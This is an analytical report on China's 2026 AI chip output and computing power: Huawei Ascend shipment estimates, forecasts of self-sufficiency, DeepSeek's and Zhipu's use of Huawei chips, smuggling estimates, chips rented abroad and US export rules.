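| Epoch AI's mix for 2026 | 0.15 | 87,000 | 174,000 |
| All 910C | 0.20 | 114,000 | 229,000 |

SemiAnalysis's figure for the whole year looks too low. Huawei passed it in six months unless its average chip was worth less than 0.108 of a B300, which would mean nearly all its chips were 910Bs or weaker. Bloomberg's forecast was much closer. Doubling the first-half count would put Huawei near 160,000 if it shipped mostly 950s and well above that if it shipped mostly 910Cs.

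The first half probably had a larger share of 910Cs than the full year will. Huawei planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for the second half, and systems built from the 950DT will not ship in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026). But the 910Cs cannot explain everything. Epoch AI thinks Huawei has enough memory for 430,000 of them in 2026. If Huawei shipped all of those and 142,000 950PRs by June, the total would be 105,000 B300-equivalents. A higher total would require 910Cs left over from 2025.

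Doubling is also a crude way to annualise. Huawei shipped 812,000 chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and about 308,000 of them in the first half. That leaves 504,000 for the second half, so the 572,000 of early 2026 were 86% more than a year before but only 13% more than in the preceding six months. How the rest of 2026 goes depends on which pattern continues:

- If Huawei ships the same number again, its total for the year is 1.14 million.
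- If it keeps its share of the market that IDC projects, which implies 37% more chips in the second half than in the first, the total is 1.36 million.
- If the second half is 64% larger than the first, as in 2025, the total is 1.51 million.

The last figure is almost exactly Epoch AI's median of 1.5 million. The extra chips would be mostly 950s, so the computing power would rise less than the count. It would reach about 229,000 B300-equivalents, the same as the highest figure in the table.

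虎嗅网 puts supply from SMIC's N+2 process, the predecessor of N+3, at about 2.6 million units, 40% short of demand. It reports that Huawei has reserved about 43% of the capacity under long-term contracts, which is 1.1 million units. If these are finished chips, the figure agrees well with the doubled IDC count. If they are logic dies, they are enough for only 560,000 910Cs, at two per chip, and Huawei's 950s, which use N+3, would be additional.

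Shipments are an imperfect measure of 2026 production, because Huawei may have finished some of the chips in 2025. IDC's count covers only China, so it omits exports. It also doesn't distinguish chips made from Chinese parts from those with stockpiled Taiwanese dies or Korean memory. With the stockpiled Korean memory and the 950PR, Huawei could exceed SemiAnalysis's figure of 62,000 even if CXMT made no more HBM than SemiAnalysis expected.

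Fist's estimate covered all Chinese companies, so the test needs the other designers too. With the institute's allowance of half as much again:

Chinese output: 153,000 to 229,000 × 1.5 = 229,000 to 343,000 B300-equivalents

against the institute's foreign total of 6.89 million: 3.3% to 5.0%

against the 11.8 million implied by Epoch AI: 1.9% to 2.9%

Like Epoch AI's model, IDC's data indicates that the institute's figure of 167,000 for China and its foreign total were both too low, and that the ratio between them stays close to the institute's original estimate.

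The allowance for other designers may be too small. By IDC's count, they shipped between 423,000 and 758,000 chips in six months, depending on how many of the "others" are Chinese, while Huawei shipped 572,000. If the other designers' average chip were as fast as an Ascend 950, the ratio against 11.8 million would be 2.3% to 3.7%. IDC publishes no performance figures for these chips, and many could be slower than a 950, which would lower the ratio.

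### Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency

Several research firms and banks are much more confident about Chinese chips than a figure of 2% would suggest. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) argues that restrictions on high-end GPUs have sped up the building of a domestic supply chain rather than slowing Chinese AI, with government backing for the strongest suppliers. It also sees progress in advanced manufacturing, packaging and cooling. It says Chinese data centres are moving from foreign GPUs to chips from domestic companies such as Huawei and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves.

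Demand is the second part of the case. 虎嗅网 cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that inference, or running finished models, will make up about two thirds of AI computing in 2026. 虎嗅网 also reports that a company that designs a chip around its own models can get 1.5 to 3 times the energy efficiency of a general-purpose GPU and cut computing costs by more than 35%. Baidu tested its Kunlunxin P800 on its own services before winning 70% to 100% of several lots in a tender by China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, told reporters that Ascend's first obstacle had been software more than hardware, and that new compiler languages were reducing CUDA's advantage.

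These are good reasons to expect Chinese buyers to choose Chinese chips, but weaker reasons to expect many more of them to be made, because even an efficient chip with good software needs a working logic die and memory. Tom's Hardware also asks whether Chinese vendors can ship enough accelerators to meet demand.

The forecasts also measure different things.

| Forecaster | What it measures | 2026 | Later years |
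|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, June | Chinese chips' share of China's AI server market | 79% | |
| TrendForce, August | Chinese chips' share of China's high-end AI chip market | nearly 90% | |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of China's accelerator market | 8% | Chinese supply overtakes domestic demand by 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | China's self-sufficiency in AI chips | 45% | 68% in 2027, 77% in 2028, 95% in 2030 |
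| DIGITIMES | Chinese vendors' share of the global market | about 13% | |

Deng breaks down TrendForce's 79% into 56% for chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon and 23% for chips that internet companies design themselves. Foreign suppliers have the remaining 21%, down from 34% in 2025. The higher figure in August covers only high-end chips, the segment that US controls restrict most. Neither figure conflicts with the February estimate, since both would be true if China made few chips and imported even fewer.

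Some of the forecasts conflict with IDC's count. IDC's projected growth of 19% would take the market to about 4.76 million chips in 2026. Bernstein's forecast of an 8% share for Nvidia would then be 381,000 chips, but IDC counted 678,000 shipped by June. Bernstein must either define the market more narrowly or have expected Nvidia's sales to fall faster than they did. The two also disagree about Nvidia's share in 2025, which Bernstein put at 40% and IDC at 55%. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that companies like Huawei were overtaking Nvidia in China, but IDC's count still has Nvidia ahead for the same half-year.

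Morgan Stanley's optimistic forecast would still leave China with a single-digit share of the world's computing power, even with self-sufficiency of 68%. The bank expects 2027 to be a turning point as advanced manufacturing capacity and domestic HBM improve, with shipments of 4.8 million Chinese AI chips, 东方财富网 reports. At 0.152 of a B300 each, those chips would equal about 730,000 B300s, or 3.1% of foreign output if that output doubles from 11.8 million B300-equivalents. The ratio would reach about 6% only if the average Chinese chip also became twice as fast, which is possible if Huawei's Ascend 960 ships in large numbers.

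Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which is another sign of strength but small beside Nvidia's revenue. The institute estimated from Nvidia's order book that Nvidia would take in at least $364 billion in 2026, and $12 billion is 3.3% of that. Huawei's revenue works out to between $52,000 and $79,000 per B300-equivalent, assuming sales of 153,000 to 229,000 B300-equivalents. The institute's average Blackwell price is equivalent to $64,000 per B300-equivalent, so Huawei seems to charge about as much as Nvidia for a unit of computing power, and its share of revenue should be close to its share of computing power.

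The $12 billion also fits the lower end of the range for Huawei's shipments better. Divided among 1.14 million chips, it comes to $10,500 each, which is 14% more than in 2025 and consistent with Huawei's price increases. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would mean that the price fell.

Bernstein projects that China's supply of AI chips will exceed domestic demand in 2028, which could contradict a persistently small share. Chinese output could then still be 2% of foreign output only if Chinese companies wanted very little computing power or met most of their needs by renting chips abroad. In October 2026 they wanted far more than they could get. 虎嗅网 reports that demand for Chinese AI chips was over ten times supply and that delivery times had stretched beyond a year, although this is difficult to reconcile with its own figure of a 40% shortfall at SMIC. Morgan Stanley, which is also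 optimistic, does not expect self-sufficiency to reach 95% before 2030. If Chinese companies wanted a tenth as much computing power as the rest of the world in 2028, Bernstein's projection would require Chinese output to reach about 10% of foreign output within two years, while foreign output kept growing.

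## How Huawei's chips perform in use at DeepSeek and Zhipu

The estimates so far take each chip's speed from its specifications. In practice chips run well below that speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for memory, for other chips or for software. What developers can actually use is:

usable computing power = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. A Chinese share of 2% measured by peak speed is also 2% of useful calculation only if Chinese and foreign chips have the same utilisation. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's utilisation is probably lower because its software is less mature. The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek, the developer of the R1 model.

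### DeepSeek trains on Nvidia chips and serves on Huawei's

After R1, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a successful training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The Ascends' weak points were stability, the connections between chips, and software. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) described the episode as a sign of the limits of Chinese processors, but also quoted a researcher who thought they would eventually catch up.

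DeepSeek kept adapting its models to Chinese chips. A week after the news about R2, it released V3.1, which used a number format designed for Chinese chips that were not yet on sale (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). For training, however, it seems to have used Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. The servers had reportedly passed inspection in data centres abroad before being dismantled and shipped to China.

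In April 2026, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting parts of V4's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. The original story, Liu's *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, added that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips to prepare for V4. Running a finished model on a chip is much easier than training one on it, so running V4 on Huawei chips does not show that Huawei had solved the problems with R2.

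In June, the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had handled "full-parameter" post-training of a DeepSeek model, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from its main body of data, and "full-parameter" means that it adjusts the whole model instead of a small add-on. Post-training usually takes far less computing power than the initial training, and 1,000 chips is far fewer than the tens of thousands that Epoch AI says frontier training requires.

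DeepSeek's largest reported commitment to Huawei is also for inference. In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives the same number. In Сизов's Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg story, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026), one source said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT, although Huawei designed and marketed the chip for training too. The story also says that DeepSeek wanted more chips than Huawei could make, and that filling the order could take over a year. A shortage of parts such as advanced memory would limit Huawei to hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000.

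Reports of the plan rely on unnamed sources. DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that the company had not confirmed the order. But DeepSeek has said that a shortage of high-end computing power limits how many requests V4-Pro can serve, and that it expects to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrive in volume, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). So DeepSeek intends to serve its models on these chips, whatever the size of the order.

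The 160,000 950DTs equal about 21,000 B300s by TPP, 36,000 by 8-bit performance and 80,000 by memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the most relevant measure if DeepSeek uses the chips to generate text. The Next Web reports that the site will have a capacity of roughly one gigawatt and will be partly operating in late 2027 or early 2028. One gigawatt is over six kilowatts for each of the 160,000 chips, but Epoch AI says an Ascend chip draws hundreds of watts, so the order would fill only part of the site. CBINEWS also reports this.

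### Zhipu's all-Huawei model

In January 2026, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, said that its image generator GLM-Image was the first leading multimodal model trained entirely on Huawei's chips, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). Zhipu used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to programming frameworks such as PyTorch.

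GLM-Image has two parts, an autoregressive model that plans the picture piece by piece and a diffusion model that renders it. MindSpore's notice also describes GLM-Image as trained entirely on Chinese hardware, but it names the servers and the framework only for the autoregressive model. Zhipu does not appear to have published the number of chips, their utilisation or the training time, so the announcement is evidence that training on Ascends can succeed, but not that it is efficient or works at the scale of a frontier language model.

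Zhipu's flagship language model, GLM-5, would be a stronger case. An article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu trained it entirely on Ascends, but adds that Zhipu has not confirmed this. The article gives the model's size, from which one can estimate what the training would have required. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens:

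6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

An Ascend 910C has a peak of about 750 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 of them would finish training GLM-5 in 35 days. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, so Zhipu could have trained GLM-5 on them as far as chip supply was concerned. But the 10,000 chips would also have had to work together reliably for five weeks, and DeepSeek reportedly had trouble getting Ascends to run together reliably.

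Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), does document inference on Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted the model to seven Chinese platforms, including Ascend, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. On Ascend, its engineers stored the model's numbers in fewer bits, merged several steps of the calculation into single operations and modified two serving programs. They report that one Chinese node then performed about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters", at half the cost for long inputs. If a node has eight Ascends and the comparison is with two GPUs, each Ascend did about a quarter of a GPU's work. But Zhipu doesn't name the GPU or give the number of Ascends, so the claim is hard to use as a measurement.

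### CANN and CUDA

Developers mostly write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, and another layer of software turns their code into instructions for a particular chip. On Nvidia's chips that layer is CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and, like CUDA, has a driver, a runtime that schedules the work, and libraries of ready-made routines for common calculations. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes moving existing work to CANN as "almost friction-free".

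Outside users have had more trouble with Huawei's chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of two deployments on Ascend, calls the move from CUDA "far from a recompile". One deployment used a language model to judge other models' answers, and the other tested models on medical images and text. Both ran into many failures and hard limits and needed many workarounds, which the study traces to the chip, its compiler, its libraries and Huawei's plug-in for serving models. Huawei's documentation covered little of this. Both were inference systems, which demand less of the software than training does.

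The hardware causes part of the difficulty. Epoch AI explains that earlier Ascend chips used a programming model that used silicon efficiently but was incompatible with code written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds support for the programming model that CUDA is built on, even though Huawei was shrinking the die.

CANN could also improve quickly through use. Nvidia's software is good in large part because demanding customers push the chips to their limits and report what breaks. Chinese developers short of computing power have good reason to do the same for Huawei, as DeepSeek did during its months of work on V4. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Li also found Nvidia ahead in frontier training in July 2026.

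### Why training is the harder test

In training, thousands of chips work on the same model at once. Each calculates corrections to the model from its share of the data, and the chips must combine these before starting the next step. A slow connection leaves all of them waiting. One failed chip can halt the run and force it to restart from the last saved copy, and failures are more frequent in larger clusters.

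Inference is easier to divide because a company can run many copies of a model on separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects only the users it is serving. In the tests by Zuo and colleagues, each copy of DeepSeek-R1 that processed prompts ran on 16 Ascend chips, and the copy that generated answers ran on 160. When generating text, even a well-programmed chip uses only a small part of its arithmetic speed, because memory bandwidth limits how fast it can produce tokens.

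### What the published measurements show

Zuo and colleagues measured the performance of 910Cs serving DeepSeek-R1 and compared it with published results for Nvidia's H100. The table's utilisation estimates include two operations per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters. They exclude the smaller amount of computation used for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones.

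| Serving DeepSeek-R1, per chip | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | 910C relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | about 1,500 | 1,979 | 0.76 |
| Prompt processing (tokens per second) | 5,655 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Utilisation in prompt processing | 28% | 24% | 1.18 |
| Token generation (tokens per second) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 0.89 |
| Utilisation in token generation | 10% | 8% | 1.17 |

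On these figures, the H100-equivalents used in earlier sections understate the 910C's performance. But Huawei's engineers tuned the software for this one model, and they took the H100 results from a version of SGLang, an open-source serving program, from the first half of 2025. The generation tests also differ in how many requests each chip handled at once.

Serving software can change a chip's measured speed almost fivefold. Epoch AI cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which the same rack of Nvidia GB300s generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another, at about 35 tokens per second for each user. The closest result from Zuo and colleagues is 974 tokens per second per 910C, at about 41 for each user. By these figures, the GB300 is about twice as fast as the 910C with the slower program and more than nine times as fast with the faster one, while its TPP is five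 times as high. The tests are from different dates and may have used different models and prompts, so neither speed ratio is reliable, but the best current Nvidia software probably makes the gap wider than the 2025 comparison with the H100 suggests.

The main published figure for training also comes from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the company trained a model comparable to DeepSeek-R1 on 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation, up from 18.9% on 4,000 chips. Throughput per chip rose from about 150 to 240 tokens per second, which matches the gain in utilisation. Huawei achieved this partly by choosing a model design that suited its chips, which a developer with an existing design may not want to do.

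Nvidia's chips do not always have higher utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on B300s in November 2026, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. These percentages are not directly comparable with Huawei's, because the two models differ and a slower chip is easier to keep busy, since it needs less data each second. Even at 21%, a B300 performs about 470 trillion useful operations per second, compared with the 225 trillion a 910C would perform at 30%.

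Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu appears to have published its training utilisation on Ascend chips. If all Chinese chips achieved Huawei's 30% utilisation and all foreign ones 21%, the Institute for Progress's ratio of 2.4% would become 3.4% after adjusting for utilisation. If Chinese chips had half the utilisation of foreign ones, it would be 1.2%. Both figures are within the range of the production estimates. Training runs that never finish are a more serious problem that average utilisation doesn't show, because they produce nothing useful.

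### Linking more chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Every chip can send 0.4 terabytes per second to any other, even when all of them are sending at once. Zuo and colleagues found that bandwidth between servers was less than 3% lower than within a server. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack. Each can send 0.9 terabytes per second within the rack, but only 0.1 outside it.

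The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. The table multiplies each chip's speed by the number of chips in the system.

| System | Chips | Quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Network bandwidth per chip (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 with B300s | 72 | 324 | 576 | 0.9 |
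| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 576 | 1,229 | 0.4 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 1.0 |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot give 8,192 chips full bandwidth to each other, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and 8 pods to a system. The 1.0 is what each chip can send into the shared network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, which would show how severe this bottleneck is, and there seem to be no measured results from a full SuperPoD.

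The design suits models like DeepSeek's R1, a mixture-of-experts model made of many specialised parts, of which each token uses only a few. In the Huawei test, the 160 chips that generated text contained 320 logic dies, and each die held one expert. Spreading the experts out means each chip stores and reads less, but the chips must exchange many small messages, which a large, fast network handles well. Other kinds of work may send more data across the slow parts of the network.

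Larger systems also need more electricity and break down more often. Connections between racks require optical modules, which use more power and fail more often than copper cables. Each Ascend draws hundreds of watts, so a full SuperPoD draws megawatts before counting its switches and optics, though Epoch AI gives no total for the system. Assembly could also be a problem, since Nvidia struggled to manufacture a rack of only 72 Blackwells.

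Linking Huawei's chips into a SuperPoD can raise utilisation and run models that would not fit on a smaller system, but it does not increase the number of AI chips in China or their combined peak speed. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 26 times as much computing power as Huawei that year. If Nvidia's chips ran at 21% utilisation and Huawei's at an impossible 100%, Huawei's usable output would still be 18% of Nvidia's.

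Linking chips together also uses manufacturing capacity. A CloudMatrix contains 448 switch chips, more than its 384 Ascends, according to Zuo and colleagues' description of its layout. Any switch chips that SMIC has to make on its advanced lines use wafers that could have been used for AI chips.

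## Grunewald's forecast of all the compute China acquires in 2026

In early 2026 Erich Grunewald, whose estimate of China's HBM supply was three times SemiAnalysis's, tried to add up every source of chips that China could own, foreign as well as domestic. He forecast that it would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be H200s that Nvidia sold legally, and about 25% would be Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that Huawei had manufactured illegally abroad through proxies. In amounts:

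legal H200s: 0.60 × 320,000 = 192,000

Ascends made in China: 0.25 × 320,000 = 80,000

smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad: 0.15 × 320,000 = 48,000

Grunewald probably measured computing power by TPP. He wrote that the total was enough to train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at the same time, or 53,000 B300-equivalents per model. That equals about 200,000 H100s by TPP, but 121,000 by 8-bit performance. xAI's cluster for Grok 4 had about 200,000 Nvidia chips, which matches the TPP figure.

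Two figures in the forecast do not quite match. At 0.2 of a B300 each, 80,000 B300-equivalents are 400,000 Ascend 910Cs, but Grunewald's calculation from the supply of HBM gave about 590,000. Those would be worth 118,000 B300-equivalents, or 37% of the total instead of 25%. Mixing medians and means can cause mismatches like this. The means of several uncertain quantities add up to the mean of their sum, but their medians generally do not add up to the median of the sum when the high values are more spread out than the low ones. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for example, the median estimates of smuggling for 2024 and 2025 add up to 639,000 H100-equivalents, but the median for both years together is 663,000.

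But that effect is too small to explain Grunewald's numbers. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for lopsided quantities, has a median of 300,000 and a mean of about 330,000 if 90% of it lies between 150,000 and 600,000. The total would have to be 472,000 for 118,000 to be a quarter of it. Some of the 590,000 chips may belong with the Ascends made abroad, or Grunewald may value a 910C at less than 0.2 of a B300. The table compares both versions of the domestic part with the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected from foreign companies, and with the 11.8 million that Epoch AI's later model implies.

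| Chips counted | B300-equivalents | Ratio to 6.89 million | Ratio to 11.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends made in China, as 25% of the total | 80,000 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Ascends made in China, as 590,000 910Cs | 118,000 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Everything China acquires | 320,000 | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Bottom of the 90% interval | 150,000 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Top of the 90% interval | 600,000 | 8.7% | 5.1% |

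Grunewald's forecast is consistent with a production ratio of 2% or less, even though it has China acquiring two and a half to four times as much computing power as Huawei makes domestically. The H200s are made abroad, so they count in both the numerator and the denominator of the 4.6%.

### Smuggled chips

Grunewald's forecast of 48,000 for smuggled chips and foreign-made Ascends together is low compared with what smugglers seem to have delivered in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is about 280,000 smuggled chips, split roughly evenly between Blackwells and older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. If half were B200s and half H100s, they had as much computing power, measured by TPP, as 130,000 B300s. Grunewald may have expected legal H200s to remove much of the incentive to smuggle. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in smuggling in 2025 to tighter controls, including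 a ban on the H20 from April to July.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods, one of which starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, nearly nine tenths of them in two cases. In the larger case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the other, tens of thousands of chips seem to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Epoch AI allows for false or exaggerated allegations and assumes that the public cases are about a quarter of all diversion, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This method gives a median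 of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds chips that buyers bring in without a dealer. The median is 700,000, but the range is wider, because journalists have found dealers who sell a few dozen chips and one who sold almost $400 million worth in a few months.

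The agreement between the two methods is weak reassurance, because their ranges are so wide that they were almost bound to overlap. Published estimates also build on one another. Epoch AI modelled its grey-market method on the work of Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the Center for a New American Security's estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used the same estimate as the starting point for its own. New evidence can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

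### Chips that China already has

A forecast for one year leaves out the chips that Chinese companies bought earlier and still use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, estimates the whole stock, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It compares chips at 8-bit precision.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
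| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low end of Zakaria's interval for the total is the sum of the four separate low ends, and the high end is the sum of the four high ends. This would be a true 90% interval only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction at once, so if the separate intervals are right, the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller. Nick Corvino made a second estimate for ChinaTalk by working backwards from what Chinese models need for training and daily use. He also got roughly 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared notes only after finishing.

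Zakaria sets this against a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which makes China's share 14%, or 9% without the rented chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report also implies 9%, because the 660,000 H100-equivalents it estimates were smuggled are about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit computation, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million without rentals.

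Zakaria does not estimate the American share separately, but presumes that the United States has some access to nearly all the rest, which would be at most 86%. The share that American customers own is probably lower. The Institute for Progress assumed that they own 75% of the new chips that Chinese companies do not. If the same proportion holds for all chips, American customers own about 68% of the world total.

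China's share of the stock is several times its share of new production because much of China's stock was made abroad. Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls of October 2022, and then 237,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s. Those H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although Zakaria thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

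According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese designers other than Huawei had sold about 1.2 million chips, but these averaged only 0.17 of an H100, a third of the speed of an Ascend 950. Together they had 29% as much computing power as Huawei's chips, so the institute's allowance of 50% was probably too high.

Grunewald's total would add roughly 1.15 million H100-equivalents at 8 bits to the 1.8 million that Chinese companies already own, an increase of nearly two thirds in one year. But Epoch AI's model implies that foreign companies make 36.5 million in 2026, so China's share of existing chips would drop from 9% to about 5%.

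### Chips rented abroad

Grunewald does not count rented chips, because the renter does not acquire them. He cites SemiAnalysis's finding that ByteDance is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. Their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, was to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. Adding that cluster would raise his forecast to 570,000 B300-equivalents, or 8.3% of the institute's foreign total.

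Renting matters so much because US rules treated it differently from buying. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a US licence to receive advanced chips, even at foreign subsidiaries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that the rule still applied, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy B300s without a licence, but it could rent them from someone else's data centre in Malaysia.

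Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data that far. A reader objected that distance should not matter for training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. The objection is convincing, because nearly all the data in a training run moves between chips in the same data centre. The developers only send instructions and receive results.

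BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through remote access. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule works through the chips instead of the cloud service. From 19 November, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which is very low:

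12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s

Even in H100s, the limit is only about 760 chips, whereas the largest models need tens of thousands. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer over several sites. A data centre can also come under the rule if it starts renting to Chinese customers after receiving its chips. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

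The rule could have had little effect on the amount of rented computing power in 2026. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose what users see. This exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Asian data centres had already begun to sound out American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, the paper's source, that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more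 if it loses all overseas computing power. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, and its forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which had not happened. But the forecast suggests that Moonshot uses foreign data centres to develop its models as well as to serve them.

Zhipu is also behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The same source said the new rule could push the release into 2027. If so, Zhipu still needs American chips for its largest models, even if it trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascends.

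### The forecast and the events of 2026

The largest part of Grunewald's forecast was legal imports of 192,000 B300-equivalents, or about 730,000 H200s, and most of these did not arrive. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports for the same quarter. Nvidia left such sales out of its next forecast too, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

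Black-market prices make it possible to estimate how many chips $2.4 billion bought. Tom's Hardware reports that smuggled servers with eight H200s cost around $330,000, which was 50% more than Nvidia's price for China. The official price was therefore about $220,000 per server, or $27,500 per chip:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,500 = 87,000 H200s, or 23,000 B300-equivalents

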